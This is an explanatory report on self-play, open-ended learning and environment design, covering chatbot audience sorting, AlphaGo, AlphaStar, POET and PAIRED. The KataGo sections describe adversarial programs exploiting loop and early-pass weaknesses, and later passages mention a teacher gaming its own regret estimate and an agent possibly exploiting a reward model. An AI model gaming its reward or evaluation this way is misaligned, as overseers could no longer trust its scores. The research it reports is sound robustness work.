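Users can also sort themselves between models. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This held even when accurate answers earned them money. If each model learns from its own users, the models may grow further apart and attract more distinct audiences. A model's approval rating could then rise simply because the people who dislike its answers have left.

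To test the effect of the feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated ratings, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. They did this five times for each of three models. On 160 survey questions not used in training, the two copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this could be due to chance differences in training, but the average difference went in the expected political direction in every run. The 90:10 split is deliberately extreme, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

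Pooling the feedback reduced the effect. In a single set of runs with a smaller model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Like context swapping, pooling weakens the link between the users a model attracts and the data it learns from. It is less certain that differences between models lead them to attract more distinct audiences. Törnberg and colleagues showed in a simulation how this could happen, but did not test whether real users would switch models because of such differences.

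## Game-playing programs trained against themselves

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) defines self-play as training an agent against itself or previous versions of itself. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go.

The opponent in self-play is exactly as good as the agent, so the agent wins about half its games however strong it gets. The opponent also has the same weaknesses. If a Go program wrongly rates a certain kind of position as safe, its copy does too and is unlikely to attack, so their games rarely contain the defeat that would correct the error.

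### Ratings and outside opponents

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes how each new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. This measured progress only relative to the current best version. To measure overall strength, David Silver and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from a tournament that included older AlphaGo programs. They also included those programs' matches against human professionals, because ratings based on self-play alone would have been unrealistically high.

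After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 4,500. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, was rated 3,739. With that gap, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win almost 99% of games against AlphaGo Lee, and it won all 100 that they played.

OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing about 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. OpenAI tracked its progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, using a fixed pool of reference agents from the project. Such a rating can show progress over time, but it is weaker evidence of performance against opponents with different styles. Evidence from outside the project came in April 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These games used a restricted version of Dota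 2 with only 17 of its characters.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. An agent trained only against itself could therefore keep cycling through strategies without improving. DeepMind (2019) compares its solution to practising with friends who expose a player's flaws, even by using strategies that would lose to everyone else.

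AlphaStar's training league has three kinds of agent, all of which start by imitating human games. Main agents try to beat every agent in the league, main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. At intervals, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains that exploiters can then return to their starting point to search for a new weakness.

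The matchmaking rule favours opponents that the agent still loses to. If x_B is the agent's win rate against opponent B, then

chance of playing B = (1 − x_B)^p / Σ (1 − x_C)^p

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest ones. Suppose an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and p is 2. It will play 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. An opponent that it always beats gets no games, but returns to the schedule if the agent forgets how to beat it and the league notices.

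In the open-source re-implementation documented in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, a main agent plays half its games under this rule, 35% in self-play, and 15% to check whether it can still beat old opponents.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind tested the parts of the league on one map and one match-up. Plain self-play produced agents with a high rating, but they were more likely to lose to their own past versions than were agents trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents. Most of this forgetting would not have shown in the rating alone. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings and made the league harder to exploit.

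AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the public ladder. Its opponents did not know they were facing it and could not prepare, so this ranking measures its average strength better than its exploitability. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later produced exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses, so AlphaStar's own exploiters probably missed some.

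### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned through self-play. In Go, players place stones on a board and capture a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations, and each step of that search is called a "visit".

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. Their adversary followed the normal rules of play. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

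The adversary began with a small, randomly initialized network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a harder one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

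The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using just 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which used 14% as much computing power as KataGo. It found a different weakness that also worked without the rule:

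| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with just 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points above the best human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

But the adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank over about 2,300 games on a public server. The results are intransitive because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice can beat the adversary.

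### Groups that form a loop

KataGo's losses had a common pattern. The adversary built a small group, let KataGo surround it with a loop of connected stones, and then gradually surrounded the loop. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the whole loop, often until the move before. For much of that time, it could have saved the loop with moves a human would easily find.

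Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop mattered by altering one or two stones to break it, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels round the loop in the network and counts the same liberties repeatedly, so the group looks safer than it is. The experiment is evidence that KataGo has a problem with loops, but it doesn't prove Wu's explanation.

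More search helped in many cases. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier adversary. But the fully trained adversary set longer traps. In five positions from its wins against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo failed to find a winning move even with a billion visits.

### Other programs and human players

Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

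The strategy transferred much better when a person used it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits per move. Other players used the attack against several more programs.

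The weakness therefore exists in more than one network. A person could learn the idea and adapt it to new opponents, so it doesn't depend on a fixed sequence of moves.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

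Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's ongoing training on loop positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

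| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The rows involve different attackers, so the rise between December and May doesn't show that KataGo became less robust. Most of the 467% in the last row comes from training the original adversary, which that row's attacker started from. The additional training took less computing power than training the transformer did.

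The nine rounds produced clear historical progress. With enough search, KataGo generally beat all the attackers it had trained against, and attackers beat earlier versions of KataGo. But a newly trained attacker, which had not seen the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits using 5% as much computing power as the defended program. At 4,096 visits the attacker won only 4%, so the defence made this attack harder. The defended KataGo was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the original.

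Nearly all the successful attacks still used loops, and differed in ways that barely matter to a human defender. One exception got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes few resources, but that the defence generalizes poorly. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, they suspect that self-play causes it. They did not test this directly, and suggest trying training methods with more varied opponents.

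### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat the weakness as unsolved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence of imperfections in programs trained this way. It computes exact solutions to local Go problems, which don't depend on any opponent. KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026), but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this alone to fix the problem.

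In smaller games, programs can be compared with perfect play. In Chomp, players take turns removing pieces from a rectangular grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, against a perfect solver. AlphaZero matched the solver on every winning turn in the square-board games examined, but only 60.9% of the time on a 9-by-10 board and 47.4% on a 10-by-11 board. It typically went wrong at its first opportunity to play a winning move.

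In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 while receiving a two-stone handicap, which provided new evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that in the deciding game Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo made up only about 7 points. The game was mainly a contest over territory, without a fierce middle-game fight, so a loop attack is an unlikely explanation for Shin's win.

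### Inflated ratings or rare positions?

The KataGo results can be read as evidence that self-play ratings overstated the programs' ability. Ratings certainly become unreliable when they rest on a long chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues estimated the rating of a version of AlphaZero on the human scale as 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which older program they used to link the two scales. The top human was rated 3,845. A player rated at the highest estimate would be expected to score about 97.5% against one rated at the lowest.

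A good way to test this reading would be to play successive versions of a program against a fixed group of outside players and programs. If a new version gains 400 points in self-play but much less against the outsiders, the self-play rating overstates its progress. Handicap matches like Shin's help when a program wins nearly every even game, although three games give only a rough estimate.

The other reading is that KataGo's average strength was real and that its failures lie in positions ordinary play rarely reaches. The evidence for this reading is stronger. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses. Researchers could test this further by counting how often loops occur in ordinary games and how often KataGo evaluates them incorrectly. They could check its evaluations against exact solutions where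 these exist, because another self-play program might make the same error.

How rarely a program loses depends on its opponents as well as its own ability. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent but only 3% of those who use the loop attack. If one opponent in a thousand knows the attack, KataGo wins 99.9% of its games. If half of them learn it, KataGo wins only 51.5%, although its ability has not changed. To estimate how far the win rate could fall, researchers need to train new attackers against the finished program and report the attackers' win rates, along with the computing power and amount of search each side used.

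## Open-ended search: inventing environments without a fixed goal

Self-play gives an agent stronger opponents, but the game stays the same, so a program that trains on Go only gets better at Go. Open-ended learning tries to remove this limit. Its algorithms invent new environments along with agents that can handle them, ideally for as long as the algorithms run. Progress is unusually hard to measure because there is no final task on which to score the agents.

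Open-ended search is inspired by natural evolution and comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike populations in software. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, small programs copied themselves inside a computer. Longer programs took longer to copy, so selection favoured short ones. *Evolving Parallel Computation* describes how much smaller "parasites" soon joined an 80-byte ancestor and copied themselves by running their neighbours' code. Programs that could copy themselves without using their neighbours' code eventually shrank to as few as 22 bytes. The programs got much faster at copying themselves, which was all the environment rewarded. Evolution can therefore continue for a long time without producing more complex abilities.

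### Sorting networks and their parasites

An early success came from a problem with a fixed goal. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For 16 numbers, the best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 in 1969. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used simulated evolution to search for short networks.

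In the first experiments, 65,536 networks evolved for up to 5,000 generations, and their survival depended on how well they sorted random test cases. The best network used 65 comparisons. Most networks soon passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from better ones, and the populations stopped improving. Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number that its network failed to sort. Whenever many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it could spread. The best network now used 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

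The changing tests can't have inflated this result, because the length of a working network does not depend on them. Anyone can check that a network works, since one that sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any 16 numbers. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the parasites. Hillis found that runs with parasites were consistently faster and gave better networks, but he published figures only for the best network from each method. Some runs with parasites lasted tens of thousands of generations, and the networks started with 32 comparisons copied from known designs.

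### From novelty search to POET

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search selects agents whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier agents in an archive, without regard to any goal. This can help when the steps towards a solution look nothing like the solution itself. In a maze, for example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck behind a wall, while one rewarded for reaching new places eventually finds the way round.

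Keeping the maze fixed limits what such a search can find, so Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes together with the neural networks that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) points out that this rule rejects any maze that is slightly too hard for the current networks, even if one of them could soon learn it. The rule also creates no pressure to improve a solution that already works.

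POET addresses both problems by training an agent for each environment. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that must cross an obstacle course. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The search starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network, then repeats three steps.

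POET creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones, such as by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. Only courses whose own agent scores at least 200 can produce offspring. To meet the minimal criterion, a new course's assigned agent must score between 50 and 300 before any training there, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. Among the remaining courses, POET gives priority to those that differ most from existing and past ones. The population holds 20 courses, and new ones replace the oldest.

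Second, each agent trains on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tests 512 small random variations of the network and moves the network towards those that scored well.

Third, POET regularly tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over. In one run, an agent learned to cross flat ground on its knees. Its copy on a course with small stumps had to learn to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the standing agent replaced the kneeling one on the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training.

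About half of the roughly 19,000 attempted replacements in each run succeeded, although some worse agents probably replaced better ones because of random variation in scores. Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without transfers, and none of these runs solved a course in the hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

### Could ordinary training solve the same courses?

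Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new agents directly on each, using the same training method and making five attempts per course. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The agents typically walked to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

A second control used a hand-made curriculum. The agent began on flat ground and, each time it scored 200, moved to a slightly harder course with obstacles closer to those of the target. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of target but failed for the two harder ones.

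*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with more varied terrain and a second training method. The 15 target courses came from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. The new curriculum started with a flat version of the target course and restored its height in steps of 2%. Direct training and the curriculum both solved some early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

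These controls are good evidence that POET produced skills that the other methods could not easily reach. They are weaker evidence about which method to use for a problem chosen in advance, because every target came from the courses POET had already solved. POET could have failed on most of the courses it invented and still outperformed the other methods in this comparison. In the 2019 curriculum test, the computing budget also covered only the training steps on the line of courses leading to the target. It left out the other branches, even though POET had no way to predict which branches would be useful.

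### Counting new environments

The terrain in the original POET had only a few adjustable features, so it eventually ran out of new courses. Enhanced POET generates the terrain with a small neural network that can grow more complex. It also has a more general test for novelty, which checks whether a course ranks the agents differently from earlier courses. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground but first among high stumps.

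To compare the two versions, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent the run has produced so far, and if some agent later solves it. Without the past agents, the count could rise when the system forgot a skill and learned it again. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising after 60,000 in Enhanced POET, though somewhat more slowly than at first.

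*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising count as a sign that an algorithm keeps producing novel and interesting environments, but the count can rise without the agents becoming more capable in any useful sense. Suppose every new course is flat and ends at a gate with its own secret combination. Existing agents reach the gate and score 150, so the course is neither too easy nor too hard. One agent then learns the combination by trial and error and finishes. Each course solved this way adds one to the count, although no agent gets better at walking or at opening unfamiliar gates.

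Real runs are less extreme, but Wang and colleagues found that Enhanced POET's agents tended to specialize in particular courses. The count therefore measures what the agents can do as a group. Testing whether individual agents have become more general would require courses that were not used in the run.

### Measuring evolutionary activity

Artificial-life researchers had already tried to measure open-endedness by how long innovations last. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives each component of a system, such as a genotype, a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component exists. If three genotypes have existed for 50, 30 and 10 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 90 and mean activity is 30. Another statistic, new activity, includes only components that have just lasted long enough that chance is unlikely to explain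 their survival.

To estimate what chance alone would produce, Bedau and colleagues use a "neutral shadow". This is a copy of the system with births and deaths at the same times, but with the individuals that reproduce or die chosen at random. They subtract the shadow's activity from the system's own and sort the results into three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
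|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows, some runs of Echo |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Other runs of Echo |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

Echo is a simulated ecology in which agents fight, trade and mate. Only the fossil record reached the third class, but it had no neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family of organisms successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which could exaggerate the growth in diversity.

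Miconi showed that activity can be high even without adaptation. In one simulation, 10 of 100 individuals died in each generation and mutated copies of survivors replaced them. At any time, a randomly chosen half of the population was five times as likely as the rest to survive and reproduce. This advantage lasted up to 1,000 generations, but offspring did not inherit it. In a second simulation, each individual received a random fitness at birth, regardless of its genes.

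Neither population could adapt, because success was not inherited. Yet both had much higher activity than their neutral shadows, and their longest-lived genotypes lasted about ten times as long. The shadow spreads luck evenly among individuals, so exceeding its activity doesn't rule out that some individuals were just much luckier than others. Miconi instead checks whether related individuals have similar numbers of descendants, as they should if useful traits are inherited. This detects natural selection, but it doesn't measure progress either, since selection can keep a population unchanged.

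### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

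- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) is greater than that of ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T, seeing more of the history before T reduces the expected error.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps being switched to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help to predict the next. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, who can learn from its moves but are still surprised by later versions. It would not be open-ended for an observer who already knew perfect play.

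Random drift can also meet both conditions. Suppose a counter moves one step right when a coin lands heads and one step left when it lands tails. The best prediction is always that the counter will stay where it is, and the expected squared error equals the number of tosses still to come:

| Tosses seen | Error for position after toss 30 | After toss 40 | After toss 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
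| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The error grows along each row, so the counter is novel, and shrinks down each column, so it is learnable. The counter therefore meets the definition of open-endedness, although it has no abilities. Hughes and colleagues suggest that in practice one might subtract the error due to pure randomness, which would exclude the counter.

The example resembles real systems such as POET. Hughes and colleagues attribute POET's novelty to its random mutations and its learnability to the small size of each mutation. A chain of randomly mutated obstacle courses would have both novelty and learnability even if no agent ever learned to walk on them, at least until the obstacles reached their maximum size.

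A system can meet the definition and produce real ability without having explored the whole problem. Hughes and colleagues note that simple adversaries beat superhuman Go programs, and conclude that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage".

### Scoring agents across a vast space of tasks

DeepMind's XLand project trained agents on changing tasks and tested them on tasks held out from training, some of them hand-made. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the project's space of computer-generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained the agents in successive generations, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous generation.

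Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks. An agent earns reward for every moment its goal is met, so one task may offer ten times as much reward as another. DeepMind therefore expressed each score relative to a reference score for the task, then compared agents by percentiles of these normalized scores. Low percentiles show when an agent fails completely on some tasks, which an average can hide. For example, if one agent gets 50% on every task and another gets 100% on half the tasks and 0% on the rest, their averages are equal, but their 10th percentiles are 50% and 0%.

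DeepMind also revised the metric as the agents improved, which can make the scores misleading. For example, if an agent earns 60 points on a task where the best known result is 80, its normalized score is 75%. If a later agent earns 120, the first agent's score falls to 50%, although it plays as before. A fair comparison between generations requires recalculating all their scores with the same reference results.

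The final agents showed broad ability on the held-out tasks and failed completely on only a small percentage, all of which were also impossible for humans. This result is better evidence of general ability than a count of new environments, because it shows what a single agent can do on tasks it did not train on.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested a later agent, AdA, on 1,000 held-out tasks. The researchers estimated the best possible score on each task by training a separate copy of AdA on the test tasks. They checked that no game in the test had appeared in training, but drew both sets from the same distribution. The results therefore show how well AdA handles new combinations of familiar elements, and are weaker evidence about other kinds of task. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training,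 as it approached the limits of its network and of the task space.

### Generated worlds

Newer systems can use worlds generated by a neural network. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that acts in virtual worlds, including ones produced by the company's Genie 3 model. The researchers divided their Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigating to something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The agent attempted the urban tasks, a reward model based on Google's Gemini scored the attempts, and the agent then trained on them.

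The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks. It also beat its original version on most tasks in the natural worlds, which are a harder test than new examples of the training worlds. Part of the gain could still come from learning what the reward model scores highly, or from quirks that all Genie 3 worlds share. Human ratings and tests in conventional video games would help rule this out. The experiment used a fixed set of worlds, so it shows that an agent can learn from generated environments but doesn't test what happens when the generator adapts to the agent.

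Many researchers now work on adaptive generation. Zong and colleagues describe systems for training computer-using agents that explore unfamiliar software, learn what operations it supports and turn these into tasks. Other generators look for environments with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable score. Zong and colleagues propose a stricter definition of open-endedness, in which the system must keep changing its own method of improvement and its capability must grow without limit. This definition would exclude the secret gates and the coin tosses, but it does not specify how to measure capability on a single scale while the tasks keep changing.

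## Environments generated to expose an agent's weaknesses

Unsupervised environment design searches for environments an agent can't handle, which a generator that just keeps adding new ones may miss. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the idea. A developer supplies a simulator with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze. An algorithm, called the teacher, sets those features as the agent, called the student, learns. Each complete setting is called a level.

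As with other adaptive generators, the training score is a poor measure of progress. Researchers therefore test the student on held-out levels, often a few hand-designed ones.

### Why low scores are the wrong target

The obvious way to find weaknesses is to reward the teacher when the student does badly. Suppose the teacher can choose between three mazes:

| Maze | Student's success rate | Best achievable | Regret |
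|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| Winding corridor | 30% | 100% | 70 points |
| Goal walled in | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A teacher that minimises the student's score picks the level with the walled-in goal, where the student can learn nothing. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the student's score, so a teacher that maximises regret picks the corridor, where the student could score higher.

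Dennis and colleagues saw the first problem in a simulated hopping robot whose teacher could push on its joints. They limited the teacher's strength at first, then raised it. At full strength, the score-minimising teacher drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while a regret-based teacher kept the task feasible.

The same distinction matters for choosing between students. The minimax-regret objective looks for the student π whose largest regret on any level θ is as small as possible:

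minimise over π: maximum over θ of [best score on θ − score of π on θ]

Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two levels:

| | Score on level 1 | Score on level 2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A has the better worst score, although it never achieves anything, but B has by far the smaller maximum regret. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, any minimax-regret policy provably does too. The proof requires the gap in score between success and failure to be larger than the differences among successes or among failures.

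### A second agent as the yardstick

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates that score by training a second learner, the antagonist, alongside the student, which is called the protagonist. In the maze experiments, the teacher places the agent, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time. Both agents attempt the finished maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. Training pushes the teacher and the antagonist to increase this estimate and the protagonist to reduce it.

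The teacher gets no reward for a maze whose goal is walled in, because both agents score zero. If faster solutions score higher, the teacher also has a reason to start with easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist fails both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.5 on the long one. The short maze then gives the teacher a higher reward until the protagonist learns to solve it.

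Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the teacher and antagonist jointly do as well as they can. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate can also miss a weakness, since it is zero on any solvable maze that both agents fail.

The protagonists were tested on mazes designed by people, with five trained agents making ten attempts each. PAIRED's protagonists solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%. The score-minimising teacher's students solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random levels solved neither.

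This comparison favoured PAIRED, because its teacher could place up to 50 blocks while the random mazes had a budget of 25. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED did worse than random levels when both had a budget of 50. In a car-racing game, its teacher learned to produce simple tracks that suited the antagonist. This raised the estimated regret, which was the teacher's score, but the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple tracks.

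### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay generates levels at random instead of training a teacher to build them. It scores each level after the student attempts it and stores the ones with the highest scores. The student then alternates between new levels and stored ones, favouring stored levels that have high scores or that it hasn't played recently. The original version, from *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), scores a level by how far the student's predictions of its own reward were off, whether too high or too low.

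Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with two estimates of regret. Positive value loss counts only the errors where the outcome was better than the student predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo is the best score the student has achieved on the level minus the score it now predicts.

They also stopped training the student on fresh random levels and used those levels only to find candidates for storage. In theory, training on random levels favours average performance over performance on rare, difficult levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training levels are random, the student's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full range of scores, so there is no useful guarantee. The excess is zero if the student doesn't train on random levels.

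On eight held-out mazes, after equal numbers of training steps and with 25 blocks for every method, the average rewards were:

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Score-minimising teacher | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Random levels | 0.4 |
| Original replay | 0.5 |
| Replay without learning on random levels | 0.6 |

The last method made only half as many learning updates as the original, so choosing better levels more than made up for less training.

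Random search becomes less efficient as levels get larger and more complicated. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms, and makes small random changes to the levels in the store. It keeps a changed level if the level's estimated regret is high. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret.

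ACCEL's students solved 53% of attempts on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than those in training, compared with 25% for level replay. The researchers also used the two-legged walker from POET, but trained one agent for all courses instead of a specialist for each. Ten agents per method then attempted held-out courses:

| Course | Level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 61% |
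| Rough ground | 23% | 73% |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2% | 12% |
| Extreme mixtures of obstacles | 1% | 12% |

ACCEL clearly performs best, though its agents still fail most attempts on stairs and extreme courses. Unlike level replay, it edits levels and starts with simple ones. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the two changes separately, both helped, but starting with simple levels mattered more for walking. Some of ACCEL's advantage may therefore come from easy early practice, which doesn't require estimating regret.

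### Learning the wrong odds

A teacher that selects difficult levels can also mislead the student about how often different situations occur. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It harms the student when the best action depends on a fact the student can't observe, because the student must then rely on how often each possibility occurs.

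In one of their tasks, the agent crosses several rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level reveals which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana 10. In the true distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time, but suppose that the teacher's selection raises this to 85%:

| | Expected reward in training | Expected reward in use |
|---|---|---|
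| Always apple | 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |
| Always banana | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |

The student learns to choose the apple, which is the better choice on the training levels but loses 30% of the achievable reward in use. The apple is the better choice only when it is correct in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77%. The mix of training levels may also keep changing. Once the student always eats the apple, its regret is high on levels where the banana is correct, so the teacher selects more of those until the student switches. Jiang and colleagues observed such swings in the training levels, and ordinary level replay ended up with lower rewards than training on random levels.

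A simple correction for this task is to let the teacher keep control of the rooms while the simulator draws the correct fruit at its true frequency. With this change, level replay produced the best agents, and they learned to choose the banana.

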